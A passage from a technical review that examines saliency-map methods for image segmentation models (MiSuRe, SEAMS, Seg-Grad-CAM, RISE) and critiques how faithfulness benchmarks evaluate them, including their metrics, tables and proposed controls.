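In the paper, $\sigma_{\min}$ appears outside the noise term, where it would brighten every pixel instead of setting a minimum noise level. The cross-entropy CE is small when the segmentation is correct, and the second term rewards noise. A high value of $B$ marks an unimportant pixel, the opposite of what a high value means in a mask that keeps pixels.

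The reference $y$ is the human annotation, not the model's own prediction on the clean scan. Where the model is wrong, noise that corrects the prediction therefore lowers the loss, so the map is a poor guide to why the model made a mistake.

The maps ranked the pancreas first, followed by the borders of nearby organs and the outer edge of the body. Koker and colleagues suggest that the model uses these borders to find the pancreas. When they blacked out pixels in order of increasing importance, the Dice score held up only until about 10% of the image was removed, then fell steadily. They interpret this as evidence that the model needs context from much of the image. However, the mask predictor had learned which pixels tolerate noise, while the test replaced pixels with zeros, so the decline may partly be due to the unfamiliar black areas.

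The method's clear advantage is speed. After almost five hours of training, the predictor takes 0.003 seconds per scan, compared with 201 seconds for occlusion. But the largest version worked well only when it was first trained to segment the pancreas. A predictor with that training may highlight the pancreas whether or not the model under study relies on it.

### Two methods for comparison

Hasany and colleagues compare MiSuRe with Seg-Grad-CAM and with a version of RISE for segmentation. Seg-Grad-CAM usually takes its feature maps from the bottleneck, the layer where a U-Net's features are coarsest. It gives each feature map a single weight for the whole image, which discards position. *Towards Interpretable Semantic Segmentation via Gradient-weighted Class Activation Mapping* notes that a heatmap for one pixel can extend beyond the part of the image the network could have used for that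 pixel. In *Seg-XRes-CAM*, Hasany, Petitjean and Mériaudeau (2023) let the weight vary with position and got more localised maps, though they judged them by eye.

The segmentation version of RISE weights each of its 2,000 random masks by the Dice score between the segmentation of the masked image and the original segmentation, instead of by a class score. A mask that gives a Dice score of 0.9 counts three times as much as one that gives 0.3. It needs no gradients and works with any architecture, but it requires 2,000 runs of the model.

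### MiSuRe: grow a region, then prune it

Unlike grid saliency, MiSuRe (minimally sufficient region) lets the mask remove parts of the object, so it can test whether the model needs the whole object to segment it.

In the first stage, the mask keeps only the pixels that the model assigned to the chosen class and sets the rest to zero. The model then segments this cut-out. If the Dice score between the new and original segmentations is 0.9 or less, the mask grows by about 3 pixels in every direction and the model segments the larger cut-out. For a disc with a radius of 20 pixels, one such step adds about a third to the area. The mask keeps growing until the Dice score exceeds 0.9, and the result is the sufficient region.

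The second stage prunes this region by gradient descent. With the published weights, the objective is

$$\min_{M} \; \frac{\lambda}{|\Omega|}\sum_{u} |M(u)| + \gamma \sum_u \|\nabla M(u)\|_\beta^\beta + 1 - D_0 - 2D_l$$

where $|\Omega|$ is the number of pixels, the $\gamma$ term is the total variation penalty, and $D_0$ and $D_l$ are Dice scores for the background and the chosen class. To make them differentiable, Hasany and colleagues compute these scores from the model's outputs instead of its final labels:

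$$D_l = \frac{2\sum_j p_j q_j + \epsilon}{\sum_j p_j + \sum_j q_j + \epsilon}$$

Here $q_j$ is the original output at pixel $j$, $p_j$ is the output for the masked image, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant.

This score increases if the masked image makes the model more confident than the original image did. If the model gives every pixel of an object a confidence of 0.9 and the masked image leaves that unchanged, the object's pixels score 2 × 0.81 / 1.8 = 0.90. If the mask raises the confidence to 1, they score 1.8 / 1.9 = 0.95. MiSuRe's optimiser can therefore improve the score by raising confidence, whereas grid saliency's one-sided loss does not change with such a rise.

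The mask has 224 by 224 values, or 50,176 free parameters, compared with 512 for grid saliency's street scenes. AdamW, a version of Adam, optimises the mask for 100 steps with a learning rate of 0.1 and λ = 0.01. After each step, values under 0.2 become zero, as in grid saliency. The paper doesn't report γ or β.

### What the comparison table says

Hasany and colleagues used images from three datasets. Triangle is an artificial dataset in which small pictures of clothing lie on a blank background, and the model must segment only the three that form a triangle. Synapse consists of abdominal CT scans with eight labelled organs. From COCO they chose eight classes, including cars, cats and trains. Each cell of the table gives the Dice score between the segmentations of the masked and original images, followed by the kept area divided by the area of the segmented object.

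| Method | Triangle, U-Net | Synapse, U-Net | Synapse, TransUNet | COCO, DeepLabv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seg-Grad-CAM, threshold 0.05 | 0.665 / 27.38 | 0.431 / 254.47 | 0.102 / 89.36 | 0.693 / 5.47 |
| Seg-Grad-CAM, threshold 0.1 | 0.553 / 16.86 | 0.348 / 203.74 | 0.082 / 74.86 | 0.628 / 4.14 |
| RISE, threshold 0.2 | 0.995 / 26.07 | 0.935 / 319.11 | 0.920 / 299.55 | 0.883 / 9.20 |
| RISE, threshold 0.4 | 0.984 / 5.83 | 0.656 / 120.76 | 0.595 / 118.08 | 0.639 / 3.01 |
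| MiSuRe | 0.965 / 0.63 | 0.797 / 11.43 | 0.775 / 12.61 | 0.810 / 0.22 |

RISE at the lower threshold preserves the segmentation best everywhere, but it keeps far more of the image. MiSuRe keeps by far the least. On COCO, it reaches a Dice score of 0.81 while keeping about a fifth as many pixels as the object contains. MiSuRe takes 3.4 seconds per image, compared with 52 for RISE and less than 0.1 for Seg-Grad-CAM.

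MiSuRe has an advantage in the Dice column because its optimiser maximises a soft version of that score. The other two methods rank pixels, and the researchers then apply a fixed threshold to the ranking.

The high Synapse area ratios mostly reflect tiny objects. At 224 by 224 pixels, an organ of 1,000 pixels can't have a ratio above about 50, even if the mask keeps the entire image. An average of 319 is possible only if the sample includes slices in which the model marked fewer than 160 pixels. A few such slices can dominate an average of ratios, including MiSuRe's 11.43, so a median would have been more informative.

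Hasany and colleagues also found that small objects in Synapse and COCO needed more rounds of growth and a larger relative area. They conclude that models need relatively more visual information for small objects. The larger relative area is partly due to geometry, since one round of growth multiplies the area of a disc by 2.6 if its radius is 5 pixels, but by only 1.1 if its radius is 50. The number of rounds is better evidence because it doesn't have this problem.

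They then used the number of rounds, the final Dice score and the relative area to predict whether a Synapse segmentation agrees with the human annotation at a Dice score above 0.9. A logistic regression classifier was right in 77% to 98% of cases, depending on the organ. For the pancreas, accuracy was 98%, but the AUC, which measures how well the classifier ranks good segmentations above bad ones, was only 0.72, where 0.5 is chance. Accuracy was probably high because nearly all pancreas segmentations fell on the same side of the 0.9 threshold. Two of the three features vary with object size, so size alone might predict reliability almost as well, but the paper doesn't report that comparison.

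### Why the learning rate decides what disappears

The settings tables show how much of MiSuRe's result comes from the optimiser. These are the COCO values, again as Dice score and relative area.

| λ | Learning rate 0.001 | Learning rate 0.01 | Learning rate 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.583 / 3.478 | 0.737 / 2.749 | 0.824 / 0.330 |
| 0.01 | 0.583 / 3.478 | 0.739 / 2.570 | 0.810 / 0.215 |
| 0.1 | 0.575 / 3.478 | 0.736 / 1.065 | 0.751 / 0.061 |

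In the first column, the area stays at 3.478 whatever λ is. Adam divides each update by the recent size of the gradient, so a mask value moves by roughly the learning rate per step, however weak the gradient is. At a rate of 0.001, 100 steps move a value by about 0.1, from 1 to 0.9. No value falls below the cutoff of 0.2, so nothing is removed, and 3.478 is the size of the sufficient region before pruning. The same happens on Synapse, where the area stays at 140.123 for the U-Net and 158.849 for TransUNet.

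At a learning rate of 0.1, a pixel's mask value can drop from 1 to below the 0.2 cutoff in about nine steps. A pixel deleted by mistake early on then usually stays deleted, as in grid saliency, because one step raises its value by only about 0.1, too little to pass the cutoff. This follows from the published settings, but Hasany and colleagues did not measure it.

The third column suggests that such mistakes happen. Raising λ from 0.001 to 0.1 lowers the Dice score from 0.824 to 0.751. At λ = 0.1, the smaller mask reduces the area penalty by at most 0.1 × (0.330 − 0.061) = 0.027. If the soft Dice score falls by as much as the reported one, that drop adds 2 × 0.073 = 0.146 to the loss. The larger mask would then have a lower total loss at λ = 0.1, unless the unreported smoothness penalty makes up the difference.

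Another oddity in the first column is that COCO's average Dice score is 0.583 when the mask has barely changed, although the sufficient region had to pass 0.9 before pruning began. Dimming the region by a tenth seems too small a change to cause this. The paper doesn't explain the difference, but perhaps the two stages compute the score differently, or growth stopped early for some images.

Before pruning, MiSuRe does no better on COCO than RISE, which reaches a Dice score of 0.639 with a slightly smaller area of 3.01. MiSuRe's whole advantage on COCO therefore comes from pruning, which deletes 94% of the region and raises its Dice score from 0.583 to 0.810. Removing unneeded pixels should leave the score roughly unchanged. The increase could mean that pruning removes distracting surroundings, or that the optimiser has found a pattern that the model segments more easily than the real object.

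### Does the mask show the model a silhouette?

The first stage cuts the image along the border of the model's own prediction and puts the result on a black background. Given a car-shaped patch on black, the model might recover the original border just by following the edge of the patch, whatever is inside it. If the model had originally labelled a strip of kerb as part of the car, the cut-out would include that strip, and reproducing the error would count as success.

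A silhouette would also explain why so many of the maps look like outlines. On Triangle and COCO, MiSuRe mostly kept the boundaries of objects, and for one train it kept almost nothing else. Hasany and colleagues think this suggests that segmentation models rely on contours in natural images, though they say the idea needs more experiments. But once the surroundings are black, a thin ring of bright pixels can preserve the shape while keeping few pixels. For a disc with a radius of 50 pixels, a ring just under 6 pixels wide covers 21.5% of the disc's area, which is also the average for COCO.

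The silhouette alone is not always enough, so some regions have to grow. Sufficient regions on COCO average three and a half times the size of the object. The organs in Synapse needed even more of their surroundings, and their maps looked like filled shapes, not outlines. Once a region has grown, its edge no longer matches the object's, but the second stage can still recover the outline because the mask is fine enough to follow the border pixel by pixel.

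On Triangle, the cut-out reveals the answer more directly. The model must pick three objects out of a larger group, and the starting mask has already removed all the others. The resulting map therefore can't show how the model distinguishes the triangle's three objects from the rest, which is the hard part of the task.

The silhouette problem is an inference from how the algorithm works, and Hasany and colleagues report no control for it. One control would keep the shape of the cut-out but fill it with grass or with the object's own pixels in random order. If the Dice score stayed high, the shape alone would be enough to produce it. Another control would start from a box around the object, so that the edge of the visible region reveals little about the object's border. Similar leaks of information through a mask's shape can distort the tests that score saliency maps.

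### A finer mask, or finer artifacts?

Fong and Vedaldi used a coarse mask to prevent artifacts. MiSuRe drops this safeguard, which makes its mask areas much smaller.

| Mask size | Triangle | Synapse, U-Net | COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56 × 56 | 0.975 / 2.212 | 0.769 / 68.078 | 0.770 / 1.970 |
| 112 × 112 | 0.971 / 1.560 | 0.783 / 49.478 | 0.808 / 1.576 |
| 224 × 224 | 0.965 / 0.627 | 0.797 / 11.431 | 0.810 / 0.215 |

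Hasany and colleagues chose the finest mask because it gave the best results overall. The COCO results are strange, however. Going from 56 to 112 cells per side reduces the area by a fifth, and going from 112 to 224 reduces it more than sevenfold, with nearly the same Dice score.

Part of the jump may come from how the method counts pixels. If it enlarges coarse masks by bilinear interpolation, as grid saliency does, and then counts every pixel above zero, a line one cell wide in the 112 mask becomes 4 pixels wide, and an isolated cell becomes a block of 16 pixels. The 224 mask needs no enlargement, so its lines can be a single pixel wide. This alone could shrink the area between 4 and 16 times without any change in the evidence.

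Artifacts could have the same effect. With 50,176 free values, the optimiser can produce fine lines and dots that raise the model's output without revealing much of the object. MiSuRe lacks the random shifts that Fong and Vedaldi used against such patterns. Its total variation penalty may help, but we can't tell how much without the value of γ.

To help separate these explanations, one could smooth and threshold the finished masks, as Fong and Vedaldi did in 2017, or shift them by one or two pixels. Hasany and colleagues report neither test. Their figure of 0.22 therefore describes the masks they measured, but it is weak evidence that DeepLabv3 needs only a fifth of an object to segment it.

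### SEAMS: preserving any differentiable output

Grid saliency preserves a confidence and MiSuRe a Dice score. Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026), in *What Pixels Are Enough?*, propose a method, SEAMS, that preserves any output $g$ with a usable gradient:

$$\min_{M,\,\alpha} \; \mathbb{E}_{A}\big[\,\|g(A(\tilde x)) - g(x)\|^2\,\big] + \lambda_\alpha\,\alpha$$

Here $\tilde x$ is the masked image, $A$ is a random change such as a crop, rotation, flip or colour shift, and $\alpha$ is an area budget that the optimiser learns together with the mask. The weight $\lambda_\alpha$ is always 2. If $g$ is the probability of a class, a fall from 0.9 to 0.7 adds 0.04 to the loss, as much as an extra 2% of budget. The loss also penalises a rise in the probability.

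To build the mask, SEAMS gives each pixel a positive activation $u$, scales the activations so that they average $\alpha$, and clips the result at 1:

$$M = \text{clip}\Big(\alpha\,\frac{u}{\text{mean}(u)},\, 0,\, 1\Big)$$

At $\alpha = 0.25$, a pixel is fully kept once its activation reaches four times the average. Raising one pixel's value lowers all the others, which pushes most values towards 0 or 1 without the sorting step used in extremal perturbations.

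The method fills removed pixels with a fraction $\alpha$ of a heavily distorted copy of the image and takes the rest from a blurred copy. The distorted copy is meant to stop the mask from relying on colours and textures that survive blurring, but its share shrinks with the budget. For class probabilities, the learned budget was between 1% and 2% of the image, so the fill is about 98% blur by the end of a run.

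Trędowicz and colleagues compared SEAMS with other methods on ImageNet classifiers. The table gives the mean probability, in per cent, that ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, assigns to the correct class. The first column averages this probability over the whole process of replacing pixels with an average colour, starting with the least relevant. The other two columns use ROAD, a test that fills removed pixels by noisy interpolation from their neighbours. DAVE is a gradient method for transformers, and iGOS++ is another learned-mask method.

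| Method | Least relevant removed first (higher is better) | Only the top 10% kept (higher is better) | Most relevant removed first (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEAMS | 68.1 | 74.2 | 39.7 |
| DAVE | 61.9 | 56.4 | 64.7 |
| iGOS++ | 59.3 | 42.8 | 27.4 |
| Integrated Gradients | 54.0 | 51.0 | 51.2 |
| Extremal perturbations | 55.7 | 23.7 | 44.4 |

SEAMS leads on tests of which pixels are sufficient for the model's output, but not on tests of which are necessary. This fits a preservation objective. In a picture of a basket of strawberries, the mask may keep only one strawberry, and deleting it still leaves the others for the model to recognize.

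On a smaller transformer, SEAMS had a much smaller lead over a random map than over Integrated Gradients. Keeping a scattered random 10% of the pixels preserved a probability of 51.6%, because ROAD can rebuild much of an image from evenly spread samples. SEAMS reached 58.8% and Integrated Gradients 28.3%. On ConvNeXt-Tiny, a convolutional network, SEAMS led the random map by 24 points, compared with 7 on the transformer.

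The masks also depend on the blur that surrounds them. Over ten images, the class probability of the masked image averaged 0.934 with a blurred fill and 0.682 with a grey one. For an image of a spaniel, the probabilities were 0.932 and 0.341. Trędowicz and colleagues therefore say that the regions are sufficient only with the fill used in optimisation.

Masks from five random seeds correlated at 0.83 to 0.87, while masks for the transformer and ConvNeXt-Tiny correlated at only about 0.3. The paper concludes that the two networks rely on different evidence. However, every run starts from the same uniform mask and the seed changes only the random distortions, so runs from different starting masks might agree less.

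Trędowicz and colleagues tested SEAMS only on image encoders, not on segmentation or depth models. The closest output they tested to a dense one was the patch tokens, the vectors a transformer uses to describe each small square of the image. These were harder to preserve than the single vector that summarises the whole image. For the smaller transformer, the cosine similarity to the original was 0.689 for patch tokens and 0.918 for the summary vector, although the budgets also differed slightly (6.3% and 8.6%).

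The design of the loss may be partly responsible. The random changes flip, rotate and crop the masked image, but the target $g(x)$ stays fixed. This works for a class label, because flipping an image of a dog doesn't change its label. With patch tokens, however, the loss after a flip compares the left edge of the original with what used to be the right edge.

A segmentation model would have the same problem, since a flip moves the car to the other side of the image but leaves it in its old place in the target. The target would need the same flips and crops as the image. The loss would also need a request region.

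## Testing whether a segmentation saliency map is faithful (2018 to 2026)

A saliency map is faithful if it reflects what drives the model's output. MiSuRe's Dice scores don't show that its maps are faithful, because the scores partly result from optimising a version of the same measure. Between 2018 and 2022, researchers developed several faithfulness tests for image classifiers. Most also work for segmentation if the mean confidence over a request region replaces the class probability, but each can miss something, and some work less well when the output is a shape.

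### Tests from image classification

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo and colleagues, 2018) introduced the test with randomised weights that Fong and colleagues later applied to extremal perturbations. Guided backpropagation produced nearly the same map after Adebayo and colleagues randomised the upper layers, so its maps can't show what those layers had learned.

Passing this test is weak evidence that a map is faithful, because a wrong map can also change when the network is randomised. A learned mask for segmentation might pass automatically. If a randomised network spreads its confidence evenly over the 19 Cityscapes classes, every pixel has a confidence of about 0.05 in each class. Grid saliency's preservation loss can't exceed this starting confidence, and each kept cell adds 0.01 to the area penalty, so the best mask keeps at most about 5 of the 512 cells, whether or not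 the original map was right.

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko introduced deletion and insertion curves in *RISE* (2018). The deletion test removes pixels from most to least important, as ranked by the map, and records the class probability along the way. Its score is the area under the resulting curve, and lower is better. If the probability starts at 0.9 and falls to 0.3, 0.1, 0.05 and 0 as each quarter of the image disappears, the area is 0.23. If it falls to 0.8, 0.4, 0.1 and 0, the area is 0.44. The insertion test adds the pixels back instead, and a larger area is better. For SEAMS masks on a small vision transformer, Trędowicz and colleagues report an insertion area of 0.822 and a deletion area of 0.257, with grey as the fill.

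As with blurred patches, the curves partly reflect how the network responds to strange images. Computing them also requires ranking the pixels, but a nearly binary mask leaves all the pixels at 1 tied, so the test removes them in an arbitrary order. In segmentation, deleting an object's pixels usually lowers the confidence there, so a map that just copies the predicted outline can score well.

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker and colleagues (2019) removed the top-ranked pixels from the training and test images, trained a new network on the modified images and measured how far its accuracy fell. They retrained so that the network would not be tested on images unlike those it was trained on. Several popular gradient methods did no better than a random ranking.

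But the map explains the original network, not the retrained one. If the original network recognises birds by their heads, a faithful map marks the heads. A new network trained on images with the heads removed can learn to use the wings, and its accuracy may hardly fall. The test therefore measures how much information about the class the remaining pixels contain, not which pixels the original network used.

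Retraining is also impractical for learned masks because every training image needs a map. Trędowicz and colleagues needed 49.4 seconds per image on one graphics card in their faithfulness tests. At that rate, computing masks for ImageNet's roughly 1.28 million training images would take about two years, not counting the retraining itself.

### When the shape of the hole reveals the class

*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong et al., 2022) describes another problem with removing pixels. The shape of the removed region can itself reveal the class. Suppose a map marks every cat exactly. Removing the marked pixels leaves a cat-shaped hole, and a retrained network can learn that such a hole means "cat". The network's accuracy stays high, so the test wrongly rates the map as poor. A blocky map that covered the same cats and some background would hide their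 shape and might score better.

The ROAD test avoids retraining, and its noisy interpolation makes the edge of a removed region harder to detect. The interpolation may work less well for large regions in textured surroundings, because the filled area is smoother than the rest of the photograph.

The leak is more serious in segmentation because the model's task is to find the shape. If a deletion mask cuts a car out exactly, the network might label the car-shaped hole "car", and the car's pixels would then be scored as unimportant. In a preservation test, the kept pixels may reveal the outline, as they may in MiSuRe. One control is to replace the car-shaped hole with a pedestrian-shaped one of the same area. If the label changes to "person", the output depends on the hole's outline.

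### Testing a mask on its own objective

Suppose an optimiser finds the mask $m^*$ that gives the highest score $s$ among all masks of area $A$ when a fill $a$ replaces the removed pixels. Writing $\hat x_a(m)$ for the masked image, we get

$$s(\hat x_a(m^*)) \ge s(\hat x_a(m)) \quad \text{for every mask } m \text{ of area } A$$

A test that uses the same score, fill and area must therefore rank this mask first, even if the mask works by exploiting an artifact. The swirls around the espresso cup would count as an excellent explanation by this standard. Real optimisers are imperfect, so a good result does show that the optimisation worked, but it is little help in judging whether the mask found real evidence.

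Testing a mask with a different fill from the one used to optimise it removes part of this circularity. Trędowicz and colleagues optimised SEAMS mostly against blur but tested it with an average colour and with ROAD's interpolation. A pattern that works only next to blurred pixels would probably fail those tests. But the score was still the class probability, which the mask was optimised to preserve and which most of the competing methods don't optimise directly. Grid saliency's synthetic digits provide a more independent check because the planted texture gives a correct answer that doesn't depend on any masking score.

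### The 2026 segmentation benchmark

Sakib, Aranya and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion*, built a benchmark specifically for segmentation. They used photographs from Pascal VOC 2012 and from SBD, a larger set of segmentation labels for photographs from the same source. The three pretrained networks were DeepLabV3 and FCN, both with a ResNet-50 backbone, and LRASPP with a MobileNetV3 backbone. For each image, the request region $M$ is all the pixels of the most frequent object class in the human annotation, and the score $s$ is the mean confidence for that class over $M$.

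They compared four methods:

- **Pooled gradients** are Seg-Grad-CAM.
- **Elementwise gradients** are Seg-XRes-CAM, the variant with position-dependent weights.
- **Grid occlusion** hides one cell of a 14 by 14 grid at a time and records the drop in $s$.
- **Fusion** is their own method, Dual-Evidence Attribution, which combines the elementwise gradient map $A_g$ with the grid occlusion map $A_r$.

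The fusion formula is

$$A_f = \alpha A_g (1 + \beta A_r) + (1-\alpha) A_r$$

With the default values $\alpha = 0.65$ and $\beta = 0.35$, this equals $0.65 A_g + 0.35 A_r + 0.23 A_g A_r$, where the last term is the bonus for agreement. A pixel with 0.8 in the gradient map and 0 in the occlusion map gets 0.52, while one with 0.8 in both gets 0.95. Sakib and colleagues don't compare the method with a plain weighted average, so it isn't clear how much the bonus adds.

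Their main measure is the target deletion drop. To compute it, they replace the top-ranked 20% of the pixels inside $M$ with an average colour and divide the fall in confidence by the original confidence, so a fall from 0.90 to 0.45 gives 0.5. They compute the off-target drop the same way for the top-ranked 20% of the pixels outside $M$, and the ranking uses its absolute value. Stability is the average correlation between the map for the original image and the maps for slightly altered copies (noise, brightness, contrast, blur and a horizontal flip).

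Elementwise gradients and grid occlusion were at opposite ends of the results. The table gives the mean and standard deviation across runs.

| Measure | Elementwise gradients, SBD | Grid occlusion, SBD | Elementwise gradients, VOC | Grid occlusion, VOC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target deletion drop (higher is better) | 0.223 ± 0.027 | 0.453 ± 0.021 | 0.287 ± 0.048 | 0.522 ± 0.050 |
| Absolute off-target drop (lower is better) | 0.268 ± 0.302 | 0.177 ± 0.125 | 0.982 ± 1.23 | 0.249 ± 0.184 |
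| Stability (higher is better) | 0.978 ± 0.004 | 0.827 ± 0.010 | 0.978 ± 0.003 | 0.821 ± 0.001 |

Fusion lay between the two on all three measures. Its target deletion drop was higher than that of elementwise gradients in all 17 runs and that of pooled gradients in all 15 runs that included them. Elementwise gradients were also the fastest. Grid occlusion needs a forward pass of the network for each of its 196 cells, and fusion needs the same passes.

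Grid occlusion leads partly because the metric closely resembles the method. Grid occlusion ranks cells by how much hiding them lowers $s$, and the target deletion drop hides the top-ranked pixels and measures how far $s$ falls. Fusion includes the occlusion map, so it shares some of this advantage. The shape of the hidden area may also matter, because grid occlusion selects solid blocks of 16 by 16 pixels, and a network can't infer their content from neighbouring pixels as easily as it can for scattered pixels. Hiding random blocks inside the object would show how large a drop blocks cause regardless of their ranking, but the benchmark has no random baseline.

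The insertion test, which restores the top 20% of the object's pixels to a blank image, nearly reverses the order:

| Dataset | Pooled gradients | Elementwise gradients | Fusion | Grid occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBD | 0.281 ± 0.196 | 0.226 ± 0.199 | 0.114 ± 0.047 | 0.097 ± 0.037 |
| VOC | 0.123 ± 0.094 | 0.060 ± 0.009 | 0.074 ± 0.017 | 0.031 ± 0.013 |

Grid occlusion, the most faithful method by deletion, comes last by insertion on both datasets. Sakib and colleagues attribute this to insertion favouring broad maps, and they don't use it to rank methods. But every method restores the same number of pixels, so a broad map can't score higher by restoring more. The pixels it selects may instead form a more coherent piece of the object. Deletion and insertion also measure different things, since a region can be necessary for a prediction without being sufficient.

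The benchmark also doesn't test explanations of a single region of a segmentation, which is what elementwise gradients were meant for. In 2023, Hasany and colleagues argued that Seg-Grad-CAM can explain only the segmentation of a class as a whole. Sakib and colleagues always use the whole class mask, so they don't test explanations for just one car in an image with two.

No method in the benchmark learns its mask by optimisation, although the paper cites both the 2017 method and extremal perturbations. Its results are therefore not direct evidence about grid saliency, MiSuRe or SEAMS.

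### What the error margins measure

The error margins measure variation between runs, not between images. Each VOC figure averages six runs, with two seeds for each of the three networks. For elementwise gradients, Sakib and colleagues report off-target drops of about 2.565 for DeepLabV3, 0.265 for FCN and 0.116 for LRASPP. Counting each value twice reproduces the published mean of 0.982 and standard deviation of 1.23, so the two seeds must have agreed almost exactly, and the margin reflects differences between the networks.

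Fusion's 17 wins out of 17 are also weaker evidence than they appear, because many of the runs share a network. Two of the 11 SBD runs also used altered settings for DeepLabV3. Sakib and colleagues acknowledge they ran no formal significance tests and describe their findings as empirical trends.

Confidence can't fall below zero, so a relative drop can't exceed 1. The average of 2.565 is therefore possible only if hiding pixels outside the object more than doubled the confidence on some images. If the network gave an object a confidence of 0.01, and hiding some of the background raised this to 0.40, that image would have an absolute off-target drop of 39 and would add 0.39 to the average of a 100-image set. The paper attributes the outlier to a "backbone-specific concentration effect", but division by small confidences probably explains a good part of it.

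### When the leakage measure penalises real context

Sakib and colleagues treat a large off-target drop as a sign that a map marks the wrong pixels as important. They divide this drop by the target deletion drop to get a leakage score, where lower is better. But if hiding pixels outside the object lowers the model's confidence, the model does use context, which grid saliency is designed to find.

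In a simplified example, a model labels a rider with a confidence of 0.90. Hiding the bicycle lowers the confidence to 0.60, hiding a similar area of sky lowers it to 0.88, and hiding the rest of the background has no effect. Two saliency maps rank the rider's own pixels identically. Hiding the top fifth of those pixels lowers the confidence to 0.45, so both maps have a target deletion drop of 0.5, measured as a fraction of the original confidence. Outside the rider, one map ranks the bicycle first and the other ranks the sky first.

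| Ranked first outside the rider | Confidence when hidden | Off-target drop | Leakage score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Sky | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

The map that correctly ranks the bicycle first has 15 times as much "leakage" as the map that misses it. Leakage could still help show whether a model depends on the surroundings of the object it segments, but a high value would then describe the model and wouldn't necessarily mean the map is faulty.

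The off-target drop doesn't measure how much credit a map gives to the background either, because it uses only the ranking of the background pixels, not their saliency values. Two maps that rank the background pixels in the same order get the same off-target drop, even if one has 99% of its saliency on the rider and the other has 10%. If a map has no saliency outside the rider, all the background pixels are tied, and the test still selects a fifth of them arbitrarily.

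The object's size also distorts the leakage score. In a 224 by 224 image with an object of 2,500 pixels, the target test hides 500 pixels of the object, while the off-target test hides 9,535 pixels of the background. A small object like this could therefore have a high leakage score simply because the off-target test hides 19 times as many pixels.

Grid occlusion has the smallest off-target drop, which is a further sign that the measure captures something else. The method ranks background cells by how much hiding each one lowers the confidence, so its off-target drop should be among the largest if falls in confidence dominated the result. Rises in confidence could explain the small drop, because they can be many times the original confidence, and grid occlusion ranks the cells that cause them last.

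A better measure would keep the sign and compare the highlighted context with random context of the same size. If hiding a random patch near the rider lowers the confidence by 0.03 on average and hiding the bicycle lowers it by 0.30, the saliency on the bicycle is justified. If hiding a region has no more effect than hiding a random patch, saliency on that region could reasonably count as leakage.

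### A fair test for learned masks

A fair test needs a model whose use of context the researchers already know. They could adapt the synthetic digits from the grid saliency paper by shrinking the biased texture from half the background to a small, randomly placed patch. If the patch covers 5% of the context, a map that spreads its saliency evenly puts 5% of it there, compared with about half in the original test. Adding a second texture that is equally eye-catching but unrelated to any digit would reveal maps that just highlight conspicuous patterns. The researchers should also train a control network on data without the bias, and its maps should assign no saliency to the patch.

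A network trained on biased data may not use the bias in every image, so the researchers should replace the patch with a neutral texture in each test image and record the change in confidence. If this lowers the confidence by 0.40 in one image and by 0.02 in another, a map that highlights the patch equally strongly in both shows where the texture is but not how much the network relies on it.

Synthetic images also make the choice of fill easier. The optimiser can use blur or a flat colour, and the test can replace the removed background with other textures from the same generator. The resulting image could have occurred in the training data, so a fall in confidence is more likely to come from lost evidence. The test can also replace whole rectangles around the selected regions, which limits how much information the shape of the hole gives away.

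Every method should get the same area, for example 5, 10 and 20% of the context. The comparison should include grid occlusion, the gradient methods, random masks with the same smoothness, and a band around the object like the baseline in the Cityscapes study.

Evaluators should optimize each mask from several random starting masks and report both the correlation and the overlap between the results. SEAMS masks from different seeds correlated well, but for class-probability masks on the small transformer, Trędowicz and colleagues found an average IoU of only 0.62 after thresholding at 0.5. Masks can therefore correlate well and still highlight considerably different pixels. At 49.4 seconds per mask, five starts for each of 200 images would take about 14 hours on one graphics card.

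The results should list every image, because averages can hide complete failures. If one method's masks cause a drop of 0.30 on all 200 images, and another's cause a drop of 0.60 on 100 images and none on the other 100, both average 0.30. Trędowicz and colleagues compared methods image by image using paired tests corrected for the number of comparisons, which would also work here. The five starts for each image are not independent, so the researchers should average them before running the test and report their spread separately.
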